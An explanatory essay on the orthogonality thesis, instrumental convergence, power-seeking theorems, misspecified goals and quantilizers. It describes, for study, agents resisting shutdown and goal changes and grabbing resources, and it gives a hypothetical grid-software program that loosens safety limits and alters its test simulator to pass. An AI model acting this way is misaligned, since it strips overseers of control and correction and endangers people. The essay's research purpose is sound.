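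Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, every feasible goal, such as making paperclips, has some possible agent that pursues it. In the strong form, this agent also need not be more complicated, less efficient or more confused about itself than an agent with any other goal of similar difficulty. The strong form does not imply that any agent would succeed at impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even.

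The main argument for the strong form has four steps.

1. Suppose aliens credibly offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty in working out how to make a great many.
2. To do this, they would ask how many paperclips each plan would produce and search for a plan that produces a lot. Both are questions of fact.
3. The answers do not depend on why anyone is asking. If a new wire cutter would raise a factory's output from 1,000 paperclips an hour to 1,800, it would do so for an owner who wants money and for a machine that wants paperclips.
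4. An agent could therefore work out the answers and carry out the best plan, without anyone paying it.

A critic is most likely to reject the last step. People who make paperclips for money know why they are doing it. If an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake had to be too unintelligent to notice how pointless they are, it would be less capable than those people, and the strong form would be false. Arbital accepts this implication but sees no reason to expect such a defect.

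Another objection is that arguments of this kind prove too much. If the space of minds is so large that one of them must want paperclips, one must also be brilliant and believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital concedes that the size of the space supports both claims equally. But the four-step argument supports only the claim about paperclips, because wanting paperclips does not make a mind worse at counting them, while believing that 2 + 2 = 5 does.

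### What the argument takes from Hume

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morality often move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how. "It is sunny" does not imply "I ought to go outside" without a further claim, such as "It is better to be warm than cold". Arbital's argument relies only on the weaker claim that an agent can settle questions of fact without first settling what it ought to do.

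Hume also thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also needs a desire. If he was right, an agent could acquire every true belief and still want only paperclips. Bostrom welcomes this support but argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Some beliefs might motivate action by themselves, but a strong enough desire could always outweigh them. Or a mind might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might even have a structure so alien that it contains nothing much like a belief or a desire.

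### Armstrong's three steps

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not cripplingly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

Armstrong first considers which agents could exist at all. AIXI maximises reward in the same way whatever the reward is for. Nobody can run it, so he imagines asking a similar being with some goal G to design the most effective agent for G that could exist in our world. If it succeeds, a real-world agent with goal G is possible, even though its designer is not. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible has to say that the designer would fail, and that a human society with enormous resources and a million years to work on the problem would fail too.

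The thought experiment assumes much of what it is supposed to show. A critic who thinks that no efficient agent could have goal G will reply that the designer must fail too. Armstrong says that most of these claims follow from the first one, and that he lists them to show how strong it is. AIXI pursues a reward signal, and Arbital notes that it would be hard to adapt it to care about something like large diamonds in the outside world. If its reward depended on a camera that detects diamonds, a photograph of a diamond might earn as much reward as a real one. AIXI is therefore better evidence that one planning method can serve any reward than that it can serve any goal.

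The second step concerns machines of roughly human ability, assuming that people can build them. Human beings already have a huge range of goals, and a machine that copied a particular person's mind would have that person's goals. Engineers could go further by turning instrumental aims into final goals. A man with a gun to his head will work hard at a task he does not care about, and the threat does not make him less intelligent. Armstrong suggests building a program in which a simple part measures progress towards G and threatens a more capable part whose goal is to survive. This could work only as well as the measurement, because the threatened part has a reason to improve the measured results without making real progress towards G.

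The third step is about machines far more capable than people. Armstrong considers two ways the thesis could fail for such machines. Convergence is the claim that they would all end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness is the weaker claim that none of them could have goals from certain large categories.

Armstrong finds convergence very unlikely, because designers who wanted G would be trying hard to prevent it. He also describes an oracle, a very capable machine that only answers questions accurately. Suppose people connected it to a more ordinary machine with goal G. That machine could use the oracle to predict the result of each possible action, then choose the one that best served G. Together they would be a very capable agent with goal G, so rejecting the thesis also means denying that people could build such an oracle. Armstrong admits that his arguments are weaker against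 incompleteness. For agents that people could actually build, he claims only to have made the thesis more likely.

### Does reason require any particular goals?

Followers of Immanuel Kant reject the view that reason serves any goal equally well. Most philosophers agree that reason requires people to take the means to their ends, but disagree about whether it requires anything more. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (2008) asks why reason requires even that much.

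Korsgaard argues that people are not required to take the means to their ends unless there are also some ends that they are required to have. Suppose a man wants to keep his teeth but never brushes them. If his ends are just whatever he most wants at the time, he is not making the mistake he seems to be making, because each night he most wants to go straight to bed, and he does. On this view he can't fail to take the means to his ends, but a requirement can guide him only if he can break it. She therefore argues that Hume's tradition cannot explain how the requirement guides anyone.

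Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason*, defends Hume's side by denying that any rule, independent of what people want, requires them to take the means to their ends. A man who will lose his teeth unless he brushes has a reason to brush if he wants to keep them, but he breaks no further law of reason if he doesn't. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, is closer to Korsgaard, since he thinks that beliefs and desires alone do not explain how people choose. But he is not persuaded that being an agent commits anyone to moral or other principles.

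Even if Korsgaard is right about reason, that does not affect which minds are possible. Her argument concerns why it is a failing not to take the means to one's ends. The perfect optimizer needs no requirement to take the means, because it just brings about the outcome, as a thermostat keeps a room warm without being obliged to. A Kantian could answer that such a thing does not really act or reason. This may be a good point about what those words mean, but it would not make a powerful machine of this kind any safer for the people near it.

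Alan Gewirth, whom Armstrong mentions, tried to derive moral rules from agency more directly. Very roughly, he argued that anyone who pursues a goal needs some freedom and well-being, so they must claim a right to them and, to be consistent, grant other agents the same right. But an optimizer could recognize that it needs these things without claiming a right to them, just as a burglar may need someone to leave a window unlocked without believing he has a right to it.

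### Moral truths that move people to act

Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. It does not by itself contradict the orthogonality thesis, because a machine might know that torture is wrong without being motivated to avoid it.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains that a critic also needs three claims to be true: moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that discovers them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that they are all true, but he does not claim to have refuted them.

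The last part is easy to confuse with a weaker and more popular view called moral internalism. One reader of Arbital's article explained that internalists usually claim only that a person who judges an action to be right must have some motivation to do it. That claim is compatible with a machine that has no morals, which might predict perfectly which actions people will call right without judging anything to be right itself. Even if the machine did make moral judgements, a much stronger desire for paperclips might outweigh its slight motivation to act on them.

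A defender of the stronger view could say that a machine unmoved by a moral truth has not fully grasped it. Bostrom can accept this, because a machine might be superb at planning and still lack whatever ability full understanding requires. Also, if "fully grasping" that torture is wrong includes being moved to prevent it, the defender's claim is true by definition, and it remains an open question whether intelligence leads to that kind of grasp.

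Philosophers have also argued that some preferences are irrational even if they harm nobody else. Bostrom discusses an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will happen on a future Tuesday. On Monday he would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the agony as much as anyone else would.

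Bostrom says this man could be excellent at predicting and planning, and so highly intelligent in the sense that the thesis requires. He takes no position on whether the man is irrational.

A dealer could, however, exploit the man. Suppose he expects a headache on Wednesday. On Monday he would pay the dealer £1 to replace it with agony on Tuesday, and when the agony began he would pay much more to change back. He would then have his original headache and less money. His loss comes from the predictable change in what he wants, not from the oddness of his preference. If he did not mind pain on Tuesdays even while feeling it, the dealer could not exploit him this way, although his preference would be just as arbitrary.

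### Would a general intelligence question its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine the argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's survival. Its first premise is that such AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. They think that both premises are true if interpreted charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each.

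They argue that the first premise requires general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second is true only of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. A general intelligence could also consider whether the goal was worth achieving. For instance, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

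A program that can consider only a board game is not dangerous. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think this broadly would never think that some things matter more than winning. They see no principled way to separate the thoughts it could have from those it could not.

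They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. But this example does not quite support their conclusion, because the general changes her instrumental aims but not her goal of winning the war. A machine could be as flexible as she is and still have winning at Go as its only goal.

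Häggström replies that a thought can be available to a mind in two senses. The mind may be able to consider it, or may also be able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go program could certainly consider the claim that killing everyone is bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the program would reject the claim whenever killing everyone left the number of wins unchanged. Greater intelligence can make a conclusion less available, as when it stops someone from believing that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" instead means "breaks the Ten Commandments", the program could agree that killing everyone is bad without changing its behaviour.

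He accepts that such a machine could think about its final goal, but expects it to change that goal only in unusual circumstances. It can judge whether a different goal would be better only by the standard of its present goal. A machine that wants paperclips and is wondering whether to protect ecosystems instead will ask which choice leads to more paperclips. It might change its goal for the sake of paperclips if a more powerful machine promised it 10¹⁷ of them for changing and threatened to destroy every paperclip it could find if it refused.

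The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine could not rise above its narrow goal and see that another goal was worthier. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips would never have been its real final goal. He now admits that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that a very intelligent mind can have such a fixed final goal, and the Tall Order would make that assumption false.

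His reply works for the perfect optimizer, which has a single goal by definition, but it is less convincing for a mind with several wants that it has never ranked. A woman raised to count sand might give it up because she also wants friends and a family, without needing any standard from outside her own wants. Müller and Cannon are right that people change their goals in this way. But people begin with many wants, including some that concern other people, and a machine might not.

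The outcome could also lie between the two positions. Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, describes a case in which minds that reflect on their goals settle on one of a limited number of goals. A mind's starting goal would then influence its final goal without fully determining it.

The practical disagreement is smaller than the philosophical one. Müller and Cannon accept that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly, but they deny that this danger has to do with superintelligence.

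### Goals that refer to the agent itself

Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less intelligent than it is will not stay intelligent for long if it can change itself, and it is hard to see how it became intelligent in the first place. An agent that wants to impress people who admire stupidity has the same problem. Arbital also excludes from the thesis goals that specify how an agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

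Even the perfect optimizer cannot accept every goal of this kind. If someone asks it to become weak, it can do so at once, but it will no longer be a perfect optimizer. If someone gives it the goal of failing at that same goal, it can neither succeed nor fail, because succeeding would mean failing and vice versa.

These exceptions look minor, but one reader of Arbital's article wondered how many more there might be. Defenders of the thesis already exclude circular preferences. The reader compared the defenders' reasoning to arguing that, because there are so many whole numbers, at least one must be the product of two different sets of primes. A theorem rules this out for every whole number, and an undiscovered theorem might also rule out some goals for very capable minds. If "any goal" just means "any goal that such a mind can have", the thesis is trivially true.

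Someone replied that excluding circular preferences does not affect the arguments that use the thesis, because friendly machines and paperclip machines would both still be possible. This reply deals with the known exceptions but does not rule out others, so it is safer to defend the thesis for particular goals than for all goals.

### The cost of keeping goals separate

A goal might be possible for a very capable mind and still make it less effective. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this possibility in the discussion of Arbital's article. He imagined a powerful mind with many internal processes, some of which tend to spread for their own sake. Keeping them directed at one goal might take constant effort, just as a charity has to make sure its managers are not just enlarging their own departments. A mind that aimed only to expand would need less of this effort.

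He also suggested that a mind's goal might have to shape many small parts of its behaviour, so that a complicated goal would take more work to follow than a simple one. If so, humane goals would be more at risk than simple ones such as making paperclips.

Christiano used a simple model to estimate how much a small cost would matter. Two projects compete, and the more productive one wins. Each project's productivity varies by chance, typically by a factor of about two. If one of them also loses a fraction d of its productivity because of its goal, its chance of winning is

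P = Φ(ln(1 − d) ÷ (√2 × ln 2))

where Φ is the function that appeared earlier in the study of language models' preferences. A loss of 5% reduces the chance from 50% to about 48%, while a loss of half reduces it to about 24%. Small costs matter more if the contest lasts long enough for luck to even out. Christiano thought a 5% loss would be regrettable but far from catastrophic. He was more worried that people would guess that a method was 10% as effective as its rival when it was really 0.0001% as effective.

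Learning could also make a mind's goal harder to replace. A postman who has walked the same round for years may be faster than a colleague who plans each route from a map, but much of his skill is useless on a different round. Minds that learn one task thoroughly may likewise mix their knowledge with their goal, so that replacing the goal would mean losing much of the skill. This counts against the idea that goals are detachable parts, but it does not refute Bostrom's thesis, which requires only that some mind could have the other goal, as another postman could learn the other round.

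### Possible minds and likely minds

A single workable design is enough to show that a kind of mind is possible. Arbital points out that if a mind can be described in a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and so that many chances for at least one of them to have a given property. The number of possible minds does not show how common the property will be among minds that people build. Authors do not choose letters at random, so nearly all printed books make sense even though nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish. Engineers do not choose minds at random either, so a property that is rare among possible minds could be common among the ones they build.

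The orthogonality thesis is therefore compatible with a world in which nearly every intelligent mind is kind, and equally with one in which most very capable machines are ruthless. Kindness might be common if social animals tended to evolve intelligence and concern for others together, or if engineers became good at training machines to be considerate. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises people for defending the modest claim about possibility and then relying on a stronger one, which makes hostile AI seem more likely than they have shown. Bostrom's own paper warns against drawing too optimistic a conclusion, since the fact that a superintelligent machine could have a certain final goal does not mean it would be easy to give the machine that goal.

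If the thesis is true, nobody can infer that a mind is moral just from its extreme intelligence. Armstrong concludes that designers must find out what a machine's goals are or work out how to give it the right ones.

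## How an optimizer's behaviour changes when it has limits

Even if a mind's intelligence reveals nothing about its final goal, an observer may be able to predict what it will do on the way there. Someone who sees a stranger at a railway station doesn't know where he is going, but can expect him to look for the right platform, hold on to his ticket and stay off the tracks. The perfect optimizer doesn't help with these predictions because it goes straight from the goal to the result, while an agent that has to act in steps has reasons to do things that a perfect optimizer doesn't need to do.

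### What a precaution is worth

Suppose a robot needs ten steps to build a greenhouse, and at each step it has a 5% chance of breaking down permanently. Its chance of finishing is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If it first spends one extra step on a repair that removes the risk from all later steps, its chance of finishing rises to 95%, because it can break down only during the repair.

The robot makes the repair because doing so makes the greenhouse more likely, even if it does not care about its own survival. If the danger at each step is instead that someone will give the robot a different goal, the same calculation gives it an equally good reason to spend the first step preventing that. Resources can help too. If the robot uses its first step to fetch a tool that halves the remaining work, it needs only six steps in all, and its chance of success is 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

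A perfect optimizer has no steps at which anything could go wrong, so it gains nothing from repairs, tools or safeguards on its goal. It also has no reason to keep existing unless its goal mentions it.

A more reliable robot gains less from the repair. If the risk at each step is 1%, the repair adds about 9 percentage points to the robot's chance of success, and if the risk is 0.1%, it adds less than one point. But if the repair has no other drawback, a robot with any risk does better by making it. This fits Norton's warning about imagined limits, because the benefit shrinks smoothly to zero as the risk does, while the best choice changes only when the risk is exactly zero.

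Limits can also remove a reason for caution. If the robot has to finish the greenhouse within ten steps, it has no time for the repair and should start building at once.

Goals that have to be maintained are an exception to the claim that an instant agent has no reason to survive. Suppose the goal is to have roses in a garden every day for a hundred days. An agent that can settle all hundred days in a single act can disappear afterwards, but one that acts instantly and can change only the present has to come back every day. If it has a 1% chance each day of being put out of action for good, it has only a 37% chance of lasting the hundred days, so it has a reason to protect itself. Conjecture similarly treats keeping the world in a target state as a separate demand from reaching it, and one that takes more optimisation. The perfect optimizer brings about complete outcomes, so it is the first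 kind of agent, but people who picture a very powerful machine may be picturing the second.

### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. These actions aren't part of chess, but they could help the robot win, since it can't play while turned off and more computing power would probably improve its play.

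Omohundro's summary of the argument, *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), begins with the claim that a goal-seeking system will try to understand and improve its own workings. This will lead it to clarify its goals and represent them as a utility function, and then to protect that function from modification and its measurements of utility from corruption. It will also protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He allowed that some exceptional systems would want to change their utility functions.

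Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word is unhelpful because it suggests a felt pull, like hunger. People don't normally have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but they do it because the trouble from not filing would interfere with almost everything else they want. On this view, a chess robot could resist being switched off without fearing it.

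### Five aims that suit many goals

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some aims would increase the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five such aims. All five depend on the agent's circumstances, and the first, self-preservation, also depends on the agent having a goal that extends into the future.

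| Aim | Why a limited agent might have it | When the reason is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | It can keep working towards its goal | A copy can do the work instead |
| Keeping its final goal | A later self with a different goal would not finish the job | Changing the goal would win other agents' trust |
| Better thinking | It will make better decisions | It has reliable advisers, or thinking is expensive |
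| Better technology | It can make more from the same materials | The technology costs more to develop than it saves |
| More resources | Matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any goal | Rivals already control them |

Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal that stops needing intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. He also points out that people with inconsistent probabilities lose money only if they bet against someone who can exploit them. Someone who never bets may not find it worth the effort to make all her beliefs consistent, which weakens the argument that capable minds will tend towards coherence.

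An agent with a modest goal may still keep acquiring resources. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips. It makes them, but there is a 1% chance that it has made a mistake without noticing. Each time it checks and corrects its work, it cuts the chance of a remaining mistake by 90%. After six checks, the chance is one in a hundred million, but it never reaches zero. Bostrom argues that if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it will keep checking forever and acquire more resources to do so.

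A perfect optimizer with the same goal stops because it knows that it has 32 paperclips. The limited agent keeps checking because it is uncertain, but even a tiny penalty for each check would make it stop. If each check were as bad for it as a one-in-a-million chance of failure, it would stop after four, because a fifth would reduce the chance of a mistake by slightly less than one in a million.

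Bostrom thinks that a superintelligent agent without rivals might spread across much of the universe, even if it cared only about what happened on one planet. It could use the extra resources for computing and defence, and would need to launch only one self-replicating probe. He is much less certain about an agent with powerful rivals, because such an agent also has to consider how its rivals will respond. Even if we correctly predict an agent's instrumental aims, we may have no idea how it will pursue them.

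### Counting goals

Bostrom's thesis refers to "a wide range" of goals without saying how to count them. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems that specify a way to count them. Like the perfect optimizer, their agent always follows the best possible policy, but it has to move from one state of its world to the next and cannot jump straight to the one it ranks highest.

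The agent's world is a Markov decision process, with finite sets of states and actions and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns each state a number. The agent values a reward t steps away γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is the discount rate.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging over many possible reward functions:

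power of state s = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest total of discounted rewards the agent can expect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already in s and cannot affect that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose a robot is in a hall. It can switch itself off permanently or enter a corridor that leads to a library and a workshop. If it enters the corridor, it must choose one of the two rooms and stay there forever. The reward for each state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Being off has a power of 1/2, because that is the average of one such number. The corridor has a power of 2/3, because that is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

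There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to "off", "library" and "workshop", each representing a different goal. A robot maximising its long-run average reward should switch itself off for two of these goals and stay on for the other four, so staying on is best for most of them. With nine rooms instead of two, being off would be best for only one goal in ten.

The main theorem generalises this for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run patterns, such as staying in the library forever. The theorem has two conditions:

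- D contains a copy of D′. This means that swapping some pairs of states turns the patterns in D′ into patterns in D.
- The patterns in D and D′ have no states in common with any other pattern that could be the single best one for some reward function.

Then, whatever the initial rewards, at least as many rearrangements of them favour ending up in D as favour ending up in D′. In the example, D contains the two rooms and D′ contains only "off". If an arrangement favours being off, swapping the rewards for "off" and the better room gives one that favours staying on. Each arrangement that favours being off therefore has its own partner that favours staying on, and the second room adds more that favour staying on.

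Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind tend to avoid being shut down, because a machine can usually do only one thing when it is off and many things when it is on. Their example is the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leads to thousands of possibilities. Most reward functions make it best to avoid dying immediately, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

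The tendency to stay on also depends on the agent caring about the future. If the discount factor γ is 0, the robot in the hall considers only the next state. The corridor and "off" are then equally likely to have the higher reward, so the robot has no tendency to stay on.

### What "most goals" leaves out

The theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but engineers choose rewards deliberately. An engineer who wants the robot to switch itself off can give "off" the highest reward. The theorem implies that most other arrangements would not have this effect, which matters if she is likely to make mistakes, but it does not show how likely mistakes are. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but add that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

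"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" says that its results do not prove that superintelligent machines would seek power, because in most real tasks an agent cannot observe everything relevant, and training rarely produces the best possible policy. The paper also does not establish when an agent that seeks power in its sense will take power away from others. For example, a woman who learns to drive can achieve more of her goals without making her neighbours less able to achieve theirs.

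An action that leads to more power can still be the worse choice for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example where one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is best with a probability of only 1/3. Similarly, a traveller might choose between a train to a junction with connections to three towns and a train to a station that serves only two of them but gets her to those two sooner. The junction gives her more options, but if she is equally likely to want any of the three towns, the second train is better two-thirds of the time.

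An agent's limits can change which option gives it more power. Turner and colleagues point out that a person could win the lottery by choosing the right ticket, but it would be odd to say she has the power to win. They describe a world with far more possible actions than any agent could try, where only one action leads to each of two states.

Suppose the left-hand door leads to two open rooms, and the right-hand door leads to one open room and two locked rooms whose combinations nobody could find by trial and error. With the same random rewards as before, an agent that knows the combinations has a power of 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that does not know them has a power of only 1/2 on the right, so it should go left if it wants power. Applying a theorem about the first agent to the second would therefore predict the wrong door.

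### Does acquiring resources promote the goal?

A woman who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up her umbrella, unless it is full of holes. Almost everyone agrees with the general principle that a person has an instrumental reason to do something if it promotes one of her goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, uses this principle to set out Bostrom's argument:

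1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources if, and only if, doing so promotes one of its goals.
2. Acquiring such amounts promotes almost any goal the agent might have.
3. Almost any such agent therefore has an instrumental reason to acquire them.

Sharadin accepts the first step but objects to the second, because its truth depends on what "promotes" means. He considers one account based on probability and another based on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that neither supports the second step. He concludes that people need not be frightened by this argument unless someone provides an account of promotion that does support that step.

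Suppose "promotes" means "makes more likely". If the greenhouse robot buys all the glass in the country, it is more likely to end up with a greenhouse than if it does nothing. But it may be less likely to succeed than if it builds the greenhouse with the glass it already has, since buying the rest takes time and the other customers will object. So whether buying all the glass promotes the goal depends on what it is compared with.

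Sharadin contrasts cases like this with a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it. Everyone would have a reason to press that button, whatever their goals.

A defender of Bostrom could avoid the word "promotes" and ask which of the agent's available plans is most likely to succeed. This works for the robot's repair, which raises its chance of success from 60% to 95%. But the answer then depends on costs, deadlines and other people's reactions, so no single answer holds for almost every goal. An agent may also have a reason to do something and not act on it, as when a man has a reason to buy a bigger van but several better reasons not to.

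Philosophers have also used this kind of argument to support mutual help. On one common interpretation, described by Sharadin, Kant argued that people will sometimes need help, whatever their goals, because their bodies and minds are limited. They therefore have a reason to want a world in which people help one another. A robot that cannot lift a sheet of glass by itself might have the same reason to stay on good terms with neighbours who could help.

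Bostrom warns against relying on an optimizer's cooperation, because an agent that cooperates only when doing so is useful will stop when it no longer is. For example, a robot that cooperates with its neighbours because it needs their help with lifting may lose interest in them if it buys a crane.

### Goals that leave something out

The effect of limits also depends on what the goal omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several goods but gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of them. More of any good makes the person better off, but the goods compete for resources, so beyond some point the robot can increase one only by reducing another.

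Suppose a woman values roses and a clean stream, but asks a robot only for roses. The robot can grow more by using more fertiliser, which pollutes the stream. With d units of fertiliser, it grows 3 × log₂(1 + d) units of roses, and the stream gets worse by d units. Her utility is the roses minus the damage.

| Fertiliser | Roses | Damage to the stream | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
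| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 15 | 12 | 15 | −3 |
| 31 | 15 | 31 | −16 |

A robot that grows roses for a woman makes her better off at first. If it keeps going, she ends up worse off than when she started, even though it grows more roses at every stage. A perfect optimizer would go straight to the last stage.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the robot eventually settles on a state, every good left out of its goal is at its lowest possible level in that state. Otherwise, the robot could reduce one of those goods further and use the resources to increase a good that its goal includes.

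The second theorem concerns how bad this is for the person. For any level of utility u, however low, the person ends up with u or less if the robot raises its own score as far as it will go and two conditions hold. First, an omitted good must be able to fall far enough. Second, the states that are both possible and at least as good as u must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. One way to meet the second condition is for each good to become less valuable, relative to the resources it requires, as the person gets more of it.

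The garden example illustrates the first condition. If the stream is dead after 7 units of damage and more fertiliser cannot make it worse, her utility never falls below 2 after that point. She loses the stream but is still better off than she was at the start. An omitted good is dangerous when it can fall so far that nothing the robot produces could make up for it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of the content and the well-being of the community, but measure only the first two. Overall utility rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly. The same thing eventually happens whichever two the designers measure.

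In the model, all the goods compete, but in practice they often support one another. A robot that wants roses has to keep the soil healthy, even if soil isn't part of its goal. It would protect the soil only while the soil was useful to it, and would stop if an artificial soil were invented that grew better roses.

A limited robot leaves people time to correct its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a robot wastes nothing, people can choose a goal that makes them better off, as long as the robot does not change the world too much. The goal has to cover the goods that people would currently gain most from increasing, relative to the resources required. When other goods would bring a greater gain, people give the robot a new goal. For example, the woman could ask for roses until she had 6 units and then ask for a cleaner stream.

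Correcting a robot's goal while it works requires the robot to change the world slowly enough for people to respond, and not to interfere when they change its goal. A perfect optimizer acts at once, so it fails the first requirement. A slower robot might fail the second, since it would have a reason to protect its present goal. The robot also has to be efficient. If it might sacrifice an enormous amount of something valuable that its goal leaves out for a tiny gain, people can guarantee no loss only by switching it off immediately.

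### How much optimisation is safe?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a related argument about goals that depend only on outcomes. They imagine a program that maintains the software for an energy grid and receives a higher score for fewer power cuts and better results in a simulated test. A program that made random changes would be unlikely to do much harm, because getting a change accepted takes considerable skill.

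A very capable program could reduce the number of power cuts by loosening the safety limits that trigger automatic shutdowns. It could then alter the simulator so that the software still passed the test. This would make a catastrophic blackout much more likely. The danger comes from the program's competence. Its designers could prevent this particular failure once they had thought of it, but there would be too many others to list.

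Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much information about their preferences the designers would have to provide:

bits of information ≥ (1 ÷ p) × K

K grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried, averaged over all the worlds the agent might be in, and p is the highest of these probabilities. If p is one in a million, the designers need roughly a million times as much information, because most of the safe outcomes they describe will be unavailable and the agent will need others.

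The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Under this assumption, someone who learned that a fire in one power station was bad would have no idea whether a fire in another was bad. Marklund and colleagues also consider outcomes that fall into groups whose members are equally good, and argue that the number of groups needed could still be enormous. But a system that could learn general rules, such as "fires are bad", might need far less information than either version implies.

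They also show that limiting the agent can help, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Instead of simply choosing the policy with the highest score, the agent maximises

λ × expected score − distance from a harmless baseline

where the distance measures how far its pattern of choices departs from that baseline. If λ is close to 0, the agent barely departs from the baseline, and as λ grows it behaves more like an agent that cares only about the score. Marklund and colleagues prove that even if the designers can provide very little information, some scoring rule and some value of λ will produce better results than the baseline. The only further requirement is that some of the baseline policies might turn out better than others. The theorem does not tell the designers which value of λ to use.

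In 2016, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of limited agent, called a quantilizer. It starts with a distribution of plans that people trust, such as those human gardeners would suggest. It ranks these plans by how well they achieve its goal, keeps only the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random.

This limits how much harm it can be expected to do. If the trusted distribution gives a plan the probability P, the quantilizer chooses that plan with a probability of at most P ÷ q. So if any plan has a hidden cost, the quantilizer multiplies its contribution to the average by at most 1/q:

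expected cost of quantilizer ≤ (1 ÷ q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans for growing roses, and one of them poisons the town's water, which counts as a harm of 1. The expected harm of choosing a plan at random is 0.001. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer chooses at random from the ten plans that would grow the most roses. If the poisonous plan is one of them, the quantilizer has a one in ten chance of choosing it, so the expected harm is 0.1, exactly the limit. If the poisonous plan would grow the most roses of all, an agent that always chooses the best plan will choose it. The limit holds even if the quantilizer has no information that the plan is poisonous or that anyone cares about the water.

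The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If ten of the gardeners' 1,000 plans were poisonous, the limit on the probability of a poisonous choice would be 1, and all of the quantilizer's choices might be poisonous. The risk also grows with repeated use. Ten independent choices, each with a one-in-ten chance of disaster, have about a 65% chance of at least one. A smaller q gives better roses but a weaker guarantee. The quantilizer can only choose plans that the gardeners might have suggested, so it is unlikely to find a way of growing roses that no human would think of.

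### Which conclusions survive

Some conclusions about perfect optimizers also apply to much weaker ones. If a goal omits the stream, neither a perfect optimizer nor an ordinary rose-growing robot has any reason to protect the stream, except as a way to get more roses. Making the robot more capable does not add the stream to its goal. Testing a goal for omissions is therefore useful even if the robot given that goal will be far from perfect.

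How bad the result will be is harder to predict for a limited optimizer than for a perfect one, because we need to know not only the goal and what is possible, but also where the optimizer starts, how far it gets, whether people can correct it and how far the goods omitted from its goal can fall. In the garden example, the goal that leads to −16 gives the woman her best result if the robot stops at 3 units of fertiliser. The Outcome Pump's owner might likewise have done well with a device that could move his mother only a few metres at a time and let him check the result after each move.

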